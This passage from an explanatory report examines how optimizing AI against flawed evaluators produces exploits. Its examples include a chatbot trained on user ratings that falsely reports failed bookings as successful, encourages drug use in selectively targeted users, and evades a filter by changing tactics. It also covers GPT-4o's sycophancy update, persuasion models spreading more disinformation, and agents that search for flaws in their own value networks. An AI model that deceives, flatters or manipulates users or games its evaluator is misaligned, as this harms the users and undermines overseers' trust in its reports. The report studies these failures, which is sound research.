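The question-answering results are informative about blind search, though the critics seem right that they are weak evidence about competent training. The model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so the only way left to raise the score was to sound convincing. Training produced arguments that did so, and they also convinced people who had the passage in front of them, much as image changes designed against a robust classifier also misled people. When the full text was available, being right apparently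 became an easier way to score well.

The programming result is better evidence. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

### Approval from users

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge other people's conversations, users judge their own, and a chatbot may know a lot about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at first. Training could find tricks only by sampling answers at random and reinforcing the ones that users liked.

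In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them because they approved when it did.

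The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would like, so these results do not show how real users would rate such conversations. More surprisingly, when only 2% of the therapy users approved of harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also follows from the ratings, because treating the two groups differently scores higher than treating them alike. Such targeting makes the problem hard to find, since a check of 50 random conversations would include none of the affected users 36% of the time.

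Two repairs worked poorly. The first mixed in standard safety data. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the chatbot's results on public safety tests. The second used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

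A similar but milder case occurred in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

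Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. But the user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it probably shared the flaw in the new reward. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy then. It began restoring the old version on April 28. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the user ratings from the reward, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

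### How much sycophancy comes from approval

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Researchers have often blamed it on training from human preferences. One reason, described in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), is that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic.

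Recent work suggests that this preference is weak overall. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer supported them. They examined three collections of human preferences:

| Collection | More supportive answer preferred | Less supportive answer preferred | Gap in points | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
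|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally supportive. Some of the overall preference is harmless, since people should prefer an answer that supports a valid claim. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions and favored support for invalid moral and interpersonal claims by a wide margin. Their general preference for support was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project about people's differing values, slightly preferred less support for those invalid claims. So the preference depends on who is judging and what they think their task is.

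A weak preference can have a large effect under search. If a reward model scores supportive answers slightly higher and the candidates otherwise score the same, best-of-n sampling returns a supportive answer whenever it draws one, even if a large minority of raters would have objected.

Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised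 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, in OLMo 3, came mostly from a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

This is good evidence against treating human preferences as the main cause in those models. It is less informative about strong search for approval, because the preference training that Yang and colleagues studied adjusted each model directly to fixed pairs of answers, without searching for whatever a reward model scored highest. Developers also often take example answers from existing chatbots, so some of the earlier sycophancy may still have come from optimizing for approval.

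### Persuasion and accuracy

A search can optimize for changing people's minds as well as for winning their approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments where language models tried to persuade people about political issues. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers had trained this reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations and did not update it, so this was best-of-n sampling against a fixed evaluator.

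With open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation themselves, the selection moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

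The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. Persuasive replies contained more factual claims of any kind, and models tended to be less accurate when they made more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims did not persuade people better than true ones. There is therefore no evident reason why the reward model would have scored replies higher for being false. It scored them higher for containing more claims and did not measure whether those claims were accurate.

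El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and were told to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, the audience compared two messages, and the model trained on the more popular one. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

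| Model and task | Rise in win rate over the untrained model | Problem | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
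| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In a typical problem, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In a check with real people, 56.2% preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, which almost exactly matched the simulated audience's prediction.

Most of the problems became more common, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's headline percentages suggest. Its summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the one with the 6.3% gain had only a 5.7% rise. The rates of deceptive marketing are also low. With 1,024 products, Qwen's increase amounts to about four more misleading pitches, and Qwen hardly sold better after training. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation.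 Competing for an audience can therefore reward falsehood, but how much depends on the model and the task.

### Judges who learn and reward models that don't

A person and a frozen reward model trained on that person's judgments may make the same mistakes at first, but only the person learns from them. A traveler who arrives at a hotel and finds that the confirmed reservation doesn't exist will check the next confirmation. The reward model keeps giving the same false confirmation the same high score, so a search can keep refining a trick that would have stopped working on people long before. A small group of users had seemed to like GPT-4o's update in a trial, but user feedback after the full release helped expose the problem, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days.

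But people learn only from mistakes they discover. A user who never finds out that an installation failed will keep approving. In the therapy setting, harm might appear long after the user pressed thumbs-up. Retraining the reward model on new ratings doesn't help if the new raters see as little as the old ones.

A model can also tailor its manipulation to users more easily than to a pool of paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, it can learn a different trick for each kind of person. The user may also change. In one of their settings, the chatbot nudged undecided users toward a risky act, such as trying smoking, and users who enjoyed it gave better ratings afterwards. That case falls outside the argument about fixed evaluators because the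 chatbot altered the evaluator.

### Whether this counts as manipulation

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Lang and colleagues use Park and colleagues' definition of deception, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An installation agent that hides errors fits this definition if a policy that training selected for its ratings counts as pursuing them. Other researchers also require that the system intend to deceive.

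Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed four criteria for manipulation in 2023: whether the system has an incentive to change a person's beliefs or behavior, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether the person is harmed. Their own definition uses the first three. It counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", one can judge intent from behavior without settling whether the system has a mind. For the chatbot that lied about bookings, only intent is in doubt. It had an incentive, because telling the truth lowered its approval, and it acted covertly, because users could not see the failed booking.

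European law puts less weight on intent. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. "Purposefully" suggests intent, but "effect" covers results that nobody aimed for. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat intent as unnecessary. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs might fall under the ban, but a hidden installation error would rarely be harmful enough.

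The argument that manipulation requires intent starts from ordinary usage. A broken fuel gauge that reads "full" misleads drivers, but nobody would say it manipulates them. Honest people also persuade others of things that turn out to be false. If every misleading influence counted as manipulation, the word would no longer distinguish a con artist from someone who had made a mistake. People judge the two differently for good reason, since a con artist whose first story fails will think of another.

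The reply is that the chatbot's lie and the gauge's error have different causes. The gauge would read "full" whether or not anyone believed it. The chatbot falsely reports successful bookings because users believed and rewarded earlier statements of that kind. Similarly, some harmless flies have the stripes of a wasp because the stripes fooled birds, and biologists call this deceptive mimicry without supposing that the fly has a plan. Training can also supply a new tactic when the first is blocked, as a con artist would. When a filter removed the lies about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips, without having to think of this itself. Once training stops, however, a system without intent cannot invent another tactic.

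The therapy chatbot's written reasoning in Williams and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether it intended to manipulate users. Before encouraging a harmful act, the chatbot nearly always wrote that this was for the user's good, and it was often willing to deceive the user to that end. Taken literally, this is a plan to manipulate. But such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, and training rewarded the harmful answers regardless of the reasoning behind them. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model learned to justify behavior that training already favored.

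If a behavior counts as manipulation whenever it exists because it misleads people, only some of the cases in this section qualify. The false booking confirmations do, and the programs that passed raters' tests without being correct probably do too. The false claims in the political conversations do not, because they apparently did nothing to persuade anyone. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify, because some of the users who rewarded it may have believed the praise, while others may have simply enjoyed it.

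## Whether an agent must search against its own evaluations

An agent that plans keeps searching after its training ends. It imagines possible actions, scores their predicted results with its own evaluator, and takes the action whose results score best. If that evaluator has flaws, the agent's planning may find them, even if the agent wants nothing beyond what the evaluator measures. People disagree about whether capable agents would plan this way, and the argument's third premise, that the search reaches the flaws, depends partly on the answer.

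### The planning component as the adversary

In the online discussion about whether safety properties need to be adversarially robust, one commenter saw an agent's planning component as the adversary. The commenter described an agent made of three neural networks. A world model predicts what each action leads to, an action network suggests promising actions, and a value network estimates how good the resulting situation is. The agent chooses what to do by tree search. It uses the world model to predict where many chains of suggested actions lead, scores the end points with the value network, and takes the first action in the highest-scoring chain.

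The value network's output is the score U. If it rates some bad situations extremely highly, the tree search will favor plans that lead to them, and the other two networks will help find those plans. The commenter could not think of any design for a powerful reinforcement learning agent that would avoid this. In early 2023, ChatGPT was exempt because it had no planning component, so it needed robustness only against its users. Language models now plan and carry out long tasks as agents, so the exemption covers fewer systems.

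Much of the discussion concerned an imaginary agent trained to make diamonds. Its value network recognizes real diamonds but gives the same score to "Liemonds", an invented material that is far cheaper to produce. Suppose the agent's budget pays for 1,000 diamonds or a million Liemonds. The Liemonds would score 1,000 times as high but be worth nothing to the designers. An agent that compares the two plans by score will make Liemonds. The participants disagreed about whether the agent would ever compare them.

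### Grader optimization and the two children

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this danger comes from a particular way of designing agents, which they call *grader optimization*. The system has an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them, and the actor's main or only goal is a high grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor aims for high estimates, whether or not the diamonds exist.

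They illustrate this with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about doing what she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well ("evaluation-child"), or about working hard and behaving well ("value-child"). At first the two act alike. Then evaluation-child gets better at predicting his mother's judgments. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the teacher slightly higher, and he starts spending time with the gym teacher instead of studying. Once he is far more intelligent, he finds that a strange pattern of marks on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, so he has every reason to draw it. Value-child has no reason to draw the pattern, because drawing it isn't hard work.

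An agent is engaged in grader optimization only if its goal is a high evaluation. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but their goal is still a good afternoon. Rewarding an agent during training doesn't make it a grader optimizer either, since an agent can acquire habits from rewards without wanting the rewards. A grader optimizer doesn't need to tamper with anything, and its grader could be a purely hypothetical judgment, such as what Albert Einstein would think of the plan.

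Turner and Baker both object to agents that consider every possible plan and pick the one with the highest score under a fixed formula. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, and any formula a person could write down would probably score some of them too highly. Choosing plans this way makes the optimizer's curse as severe as it can be.

They argue that separating the actor from the grader is at fault because the problem appears whatever the goal is. A grader that can't be fooled seems as hard to build for planting flowers or petting dogs as for human values, although those goals are much simpler. This is good evidence that the complexity of human values is not the whole problem. But it doesn't show that the separation is to blame, because any sufficiently strong search over real-world plans would have the same problem with a goal like planting flowers.

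Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Adding more graders, or improving the grader along with the actor, would still leave one part of the system trying to trick another. Turner allowed exceptions, such as a grader that approves exactly one plan, written out in advance. That grader is safe to maximize, but people have already done the planning.

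### An agent that chooses its own thoughts

The alternative is to build something like value-child. Turner thinks of values as large collections of *shards*, or learned influences on decisions. A person who values candy has habits such as reaching for it when hungry, but could lose several of these habits and still value candy, so the collection doesn't have to be exactly right. Similarly, a person obsessed with pink diamonds and a person obsessed with white ones would both end up making diamonds.

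In Turner's story, value-child arrives at school and hears his friends discussing a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through math class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. His values determined what he thought about and did, but he never looked for the plan that would make him feel most hard-working.

A commenter in the robustness discussion used the same idea to dispute the claim that planning is adversarial. A capable agent chooses how to think as well as how to act, so it can predict the results of a planning method. If it knows that its judgment can be fooled, it can predict that choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans will give it a plan that fools it. That would produce few diamonds, so an agent that wants diamonds won't plan that way.

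In the earlier example, an evaluator overrates one candidate in a million by 100 points, and the average value of the winner starts to fall if the search goes much beyond 100,000 candidates. An agent that knew this about its own evaluator would stop by then, because searching further would be worse by its own standards.

But the agent can avoid only what it regards as a mistake. It fails at its own goal if a plan tricks it into expecting diamonds that never appear. If it counts Liemonds as diamonds, though, making a million Liemonds is a success by its own standard, and reflection gives it no reason to hold back. The commenter who blamed the planning component compared this to a person who values saving lives and concludes that copying people's minds into a computer would save them, though nothing in that person's upbringing or evolution involved lives of that kind. The person is applying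 a value to a new case, not looking for a loophole.

The defender of reflective agents replied that an agent would still be unlikely to discover Liemonds. Making them takes different steps from making diamonds, and training has strengthened only the steps that led to diamonds. An agent that wants more diamonds will ask how they are made and learn about them from books and jewelers. The other commenter thought this underestimated a smart agent, which would compare many plans and generalize from what it knows. In this commenter's view, an agent that can think of opening a print shop to earn money can also think of printing money. The defender agreed that it could think of this but saw no reason why it would want to.

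They also disagreed about whether training would leave the agent with a habit of trying odd tricks. Suppose the agent stumbles on a new flaw in its value network every 100 training steps, and people's corrections take 50 steps to fix each one. Until the fix, exploiting the flaw is rewarded, so training strengthens the habit. The fix removes the reward for that trick but may leave the habit in place until the next flaw turns up. The defender expected the habit to fade because ordinary diamond-making is rewarded the whole time. An experiment could answer this, but the two argued only from general principles.

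### How much selection planning involves

Another objection is that value-child also selects plans. He may rule out most possibilities, but he still picks whatever looks best among the rest, and one of those could fool him. Turner replied that most of Turner's own planning sessions involve at most three plans, and that the result depends mostly on which plans come to mind. The small number limits the risk, because choosing among three plans can at most triple the chance of a flawed one.

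Turner's own sketch of such an agent is less reassuring. The program starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes to it. It adopts the first change that raises the plan's score on its diamond evaluation, then repeats until it finds no more improvements. This is hill climbing, the method that found nearly blank images that OpenCLIP scored above real photographs. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, and a good source of suggested changes could keep the plans sensible. As written, though, the program's only safeguard is the quality of those suggestions.

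The defender in the robustness discussion conceded that an agent that simply runs a tree search over its value network is optimizing that network's output. Whether capable agents would work that way remained in dispute.

Some existing agents do search against their own evaluations. KataGo chooses its moves by a tree search that relies on its network's evaluations. The network misjudged losing ring positions, but KataGo's own planning apparently led it into them too rarely for self-play to correct the error, and it took a trained opponent to steer it there. The robot arm chose more unsafe movements as it compared more proposals, even without an opponent. Planning against a flawed evaluator therefore leads an agent to some of the evaluator's flaws but not others, even when the agent doesn't reflect on its methods.

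### Harmful ideas, competition and extreme goals

People are the main evidence that reflective agents can manage with imperfect values, but one commenter on Turner and Baker's argument thought they were evidence against it, because people often talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner attributed most such cases to other people who design ideas to win converts. The commenter replied that many came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than the original argument had assumed. If people regularly find such ideas with the limited thinking they do, an AI that thinks as much as a whole society might find more.

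The same commenter worried that if two AI systems start with equal resources and only one searches for the best possible plan, that one should outcompete the other. Turner replied that exhaustive search is wasteful because the agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. That is a good argument against considering *every* plan, but nobody can build an agent that does so. Developers decide whether to add a bit more search, which often improves results, as it did in the search for mathematical proofs. Another commenter pointed out that if planning is useful and developers can't be persuaded to give it up, somebody will have to make it safe.

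Another objection is that values must survive strong optimization to be useful. Turner proposed training an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it for collecting them. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res, doubts that this would work. Soares expects the AI to learn fragmentary values that merely correlated with the training goal, and the best possible world according to those values to be full of something other than diamonds. In Soares's view, even partial success would not teach anyone how to aim an idealized agent with unlimited computing power.

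This assumes that the AI would eventually push its fragments to their extreme, which Turner denies. Another commenter gave a reason to expect that it would. Suppose value-child has to study remotely on a tropical island, with a grandmother who never disciplines him. The situations that triggered his habits of hard work are gone. To do well, he has to notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal and plan for it. Explicit goals help people cope with new situations, but a person can follow one to an extreme, as when someone kind adopts a theory about the greater good and does terrible things in its name. The reply was that very few people do this, because their older feelings hold them back. It is unclear whether the same would be true of an AI much better than people at acting on its conclusions.

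### Training without an attacker

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, objects to comparing alignment with computer security. A security engineer has to assume that an adversary is looking for a flaw to exploit. Training a model involves no such adversary unless it has already produced a system that aims to cause harm.

Pope is right that a search is usually a weaker threat than an informed attacker, who can go straight to a known flaw. But a search can still find flaws when there is no attacker, as happened with the simulated robots that got free energy from the ground.

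Turner's proposal also depends on training. Value-child's mother might give him candy and praise when he works hard. If she sometimes praises him for looking busy, she will strengthen his tendency to look busy too. Avoiding grader optimization therefore keeps the agent's own planning from searching against a flawed evaluator, but the training process still searches against one.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, examines alignment methods in which one AI system helps to train or check another. For each method, it estimates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The incentive is low when the main system only imitates the helper. The paper rates many other methods as having a high risk of exploitation and none as free of it, though these ratings are subjective. FAR AI worries most about flaws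 in the helper, because they can affect whether the main system becomes aligned. A main system that is already aligned might be safe even if an attacker could fool it.

### Drawing a face and maximizing a face score

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects to the idea that a slightly wrong version of human values would be disastrous. Image generators learned human faces from examples, and the faces they draw have noses and everything else, though someone might have predicted that a program with an imperfect grasp of faces would leave out something essential. A model might learn human values equally well.

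The usual reply is that an image generator draws *typical* faces, while a planner looks for the *highest-scoring* plan. The experiments on image classifiers support this distinction, since searching through a generator's codes gave much more recognizable pictures than searching over pixels. The same may apply to language. One commenter on Turner and Baker's argument expected GPT-3 to write a reasonable essay praising a company if asked for one. The commenter expected a search for the 600-token text that GPT-3 scored as most likely to be such an essay to return the word "good" over and over.

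Moderate selection can still be safe. The defender of reflective agents bet that if someone generated 10,000 faces and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, all five would still be faces. That seems likely. If the generator produces a non-face that the classifier scores highly once in a billion images, the chance of getting one among 10,000 is about one in 100,000. Grace's argument therefore works for an agent that mostly does what is typical given its training and selects only a little.

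Sampling and maximizing are also the two ends of a scale. Suppose an agent would ordinarily come up with a plan with probability P₀, and that it now favors high scores by choosing the plan with a probability proportional to

P₀ × exp(U/T).

This maximizes the average score minus T times the KL divergence from the agent's ordinary behavior. When T is large, the agent behaves almost as usual, and as T shrinks toward zero, it gets closer to maximizing the average score alone.

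No value of T works well with the evaluator that overrates one plan in a million by 100 points. At T = 10, the agent picks an overrated plan about 2% of the time, and its other plans are on average only 0.1 points better than without selection. At T = 5, it picks an overrated plan 99.8% of the time. If the evaluator's scores could never exceed 5, an agent at T = 1 would improve its plans by one point on average and pick an overrated one less than once in 10,000 choices. So sampling instead of maximizing protects an agent only if its evaluator's errors are not too large.

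### Whether the search will reach the flaws

The third premise holds most clearly for agents that compare many plans by a fixed score and have no way to question that method. Turner and Baker argue that an agent need not work like this, and their critics argue that developers may build agents that do because search is useful. Both arguments are good, but neither shows what a highly capable agent would do by default, so the premise can't be assumed for planning in general.

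Reflection also protects designers less than its defenders suggest. It gives an agent a reason to avoid plans that would disappoint the agent, but no reason to avoid plans that would please it and disappoint its designers. Safety from those plans depends on whether the agent happens to think of them, and a more inventive agent will think of more.

Experiments could test the part of the dispute that concerns reflection. In the robot-arm study, the researchers set the number of proposals. A new experiment could instead tell an agent how often its evaluator is wrong, let it decide how long to search, and check whether it stops before the true value of its choices begins to fall.

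## Three definitions of an adversary, applied to search

The fifth premise of the argument about strong search is that selecting flawed candidates is what an adversary would do. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an adversary. Some people require a hostile aim, some an opposing player in a game, and others only a process that finds failures.

### Adversaries with hostile aims

Under the narrowest definition, an adversary aims to make the other party lose, or pursues a goal it knows conflicts with theirs. Applying this definition to a machine requires a way to tell what the machine is aiming for.

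*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 50 and the garage is worth 20, so the fire leaves Bob 30 better off. If the insurance were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, which is more than 30, so Bob intends the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so destroying the car is a side effect.

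Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people. If one death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the test has to treat both deaths as guaranteed. It also has to use the smallest set of outcomes that changes his choice, because otherwise any side effect could be added to the set.

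Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Suppose a video app is rewarded whenever the user's screen is playing, and the best outcome for the app is that the user falls asleep with the screen on. Under the older definition, the app intends this even if it can't affect whether anyone falls asleep. Ward and colleagues correct this by limiting what an agent can intend to what it believes it can influence.

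We can treat the search that produced the peacock static as an agent whose utility is AlexNet's score. The search intends the high score, because another image guaranteed the same score would be just as good. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The pixels affect the score, but whether the image really shows a peacock does not, so AlexNet's mistake is an unintended side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

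The installation agent that hides error messages is a harder case. The user's belief that the installation worked does lie on such a path, because it leads to approval. The agent therefore intends the user to hold the belief, but doesn't intend the belief to be false. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar split in a version of the trolley problem, where someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. The person intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if one variable covers both. Similarly, the agent would intend to deceive the user if a modeler combined the belief and its falsity into a single variable, "the user is deceived".

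A burglar doesn't meet the first half of the intentional definition. The burglar wants the jewels and would take them even if the theft left the owner no worse off, so the owner's loss is a side effect. A scheming agent with a rival aim W need not want its overseers to lose anything either. Both count as adversaries only because they know that their goals conflict with someone else's. Lawyers have a related idea, *indirect intent*, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. A blind search has no knowledge of a conflict, because nothing in it represents what the designer wants.

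Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioral test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

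The behavioral test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioral definition can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. It would apply to the evolutionary program too, because the program would stop replacing images if every image already had the maximum score.

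*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If someone moved the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse learned of this, it would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

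By Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent while it is training a policy, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts. The search for peacock images also passes the test, because it would have returned different images if different pixels had raised AlexNet's score.

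*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this test's verdict can change when a modeler adds variables for how a system's parts work, even though the system is essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects to a yes-or-no answer and proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness.

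A blind search can be an agent in this sense without being hostile. We can test for hostility by changing what the designer wants while keeping the scores the same. If Nguyen and colleagues had wanted static, their program would have produced the same images, which would have counted as successes. A scheming agent would behave differently if its overseers came to share its aim, because it would have nothing left to hide.

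### Adversaries as players in a game

In game theory, an adversary is a player whose payoff opposes yours and who responds to your choice, whatever their intentions. In the purest case, a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald applied this to decisions under uncertainty. The statistician chooses a rule for making decisions from data, nature "chooses" the true state of the world, and the statistician's loss depends on both. Wald studied the *minimax* rule, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible. Suppose using a strict evaluator always means a loss of 3, and it has no exploits. Using a second evaluator means no loss unless it has a flaw that matters, in which case the loss is 10. The worst case is 3 for the strict evaluator and 10 for the second, so minimax favors the strict one.

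One objection to minimax is that nature does not respond to the choice of evaluator. If the chance of a flaw that matters is 5%, it stays 5% whichever evaluator is chosen, and the less strict one loses only 0.5 on average. Minimax is then too pessimistic, because the strict evaluator has the lower average loss only if the chance exceeds 30%. Wald conceded that nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but thought it might be reasonable to act as if it did when nature's choice is unknown.

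That objection is weaker when the opponent is a search. The search's results depend on which evaluator the designer picked, and a flaw in that evaluator is more likely to matter the harder the search is. A rare flaw that is almost harmless in a short search can become likely to determine the result of a long one. A designer who estimates the risk from how often flaws occur in ordinary use will greatly underestimate it.

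The payoffs fit less well. A search's payoff is U, which usually agrees with V over much of its range, so the search often helps the designer. It works against the designer only where higher-scoring candidates are worse, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart cases. The same search can therefore help at low search pressure and harm at high pressure. Even then, it differs from a zero-sum opponent. If a flaw ties with many good candidates for the top score, a zero-sum opponent always picks the flaw, while a search that breaks ties at random rarely does.

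#### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Computer scientists who analyze randomized algorithms distinguish two kinds of adversary. An *oblivious* adversary knows the algorithm but must choose all its inputs before seeing any of the algorithm's random choices. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each input after seeing the results of earlier ones. Suppose an inspector checks 10 of a report's 100 pages, chosen at random. If a cheat must finish the report before the inspection and includes one false page, the inspector finds it 10% of the time. If the cheat can see which pages the inspector has checked and then write the false page among the rest, the inspector never finds it.

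If an algorithm makes no random choices, the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries disappears, because an opponent who knows the algorithm can work out every answer in advance. Most evaluators in this report's sense, such as AlexNet, make no random choices when they score an image. But a search usually starts without knowing where the flaws are, so seeing the scores helps it a great deal. Best-of-n sampling is oblivious in that it draws its candidates without using any scores, though unlike the oblivious adversary of theory, it does not choose the worst inputs. Hill climbing and evolution are adaptive, which is why hill climbing did so much better than random sampling against the linear model with 10,000 inputs.

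#### Two devils and two computers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared two kinds of devil in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in a passage quoted in the essay *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*. He described science as a game against disorganization and asked whether that enemy is a force opposed to order or merely the absence of order. The *Manichaean* devil is a cunning opponent that bluffs and changes its tactics when people start to understand them. The *Augustinian* devil is only disorder and human ignorance. It may be very hard to understand, but it will not change its behavior to keep anyone confused.

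Blind search fits neither description exactly. It doesn't bluff or conceal its method, but if someone repairs the flaw it exploited and runs it again, it may well find another. After the first repair to the replication test, Ofria's digital organisms got past it in a new way, although nothing in them represented the repair or the person who made it.

Anderson and Needham draw a similar contrast for computer security in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). In their terms, most programmers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Someone who designs a protocol for a hostile network is programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

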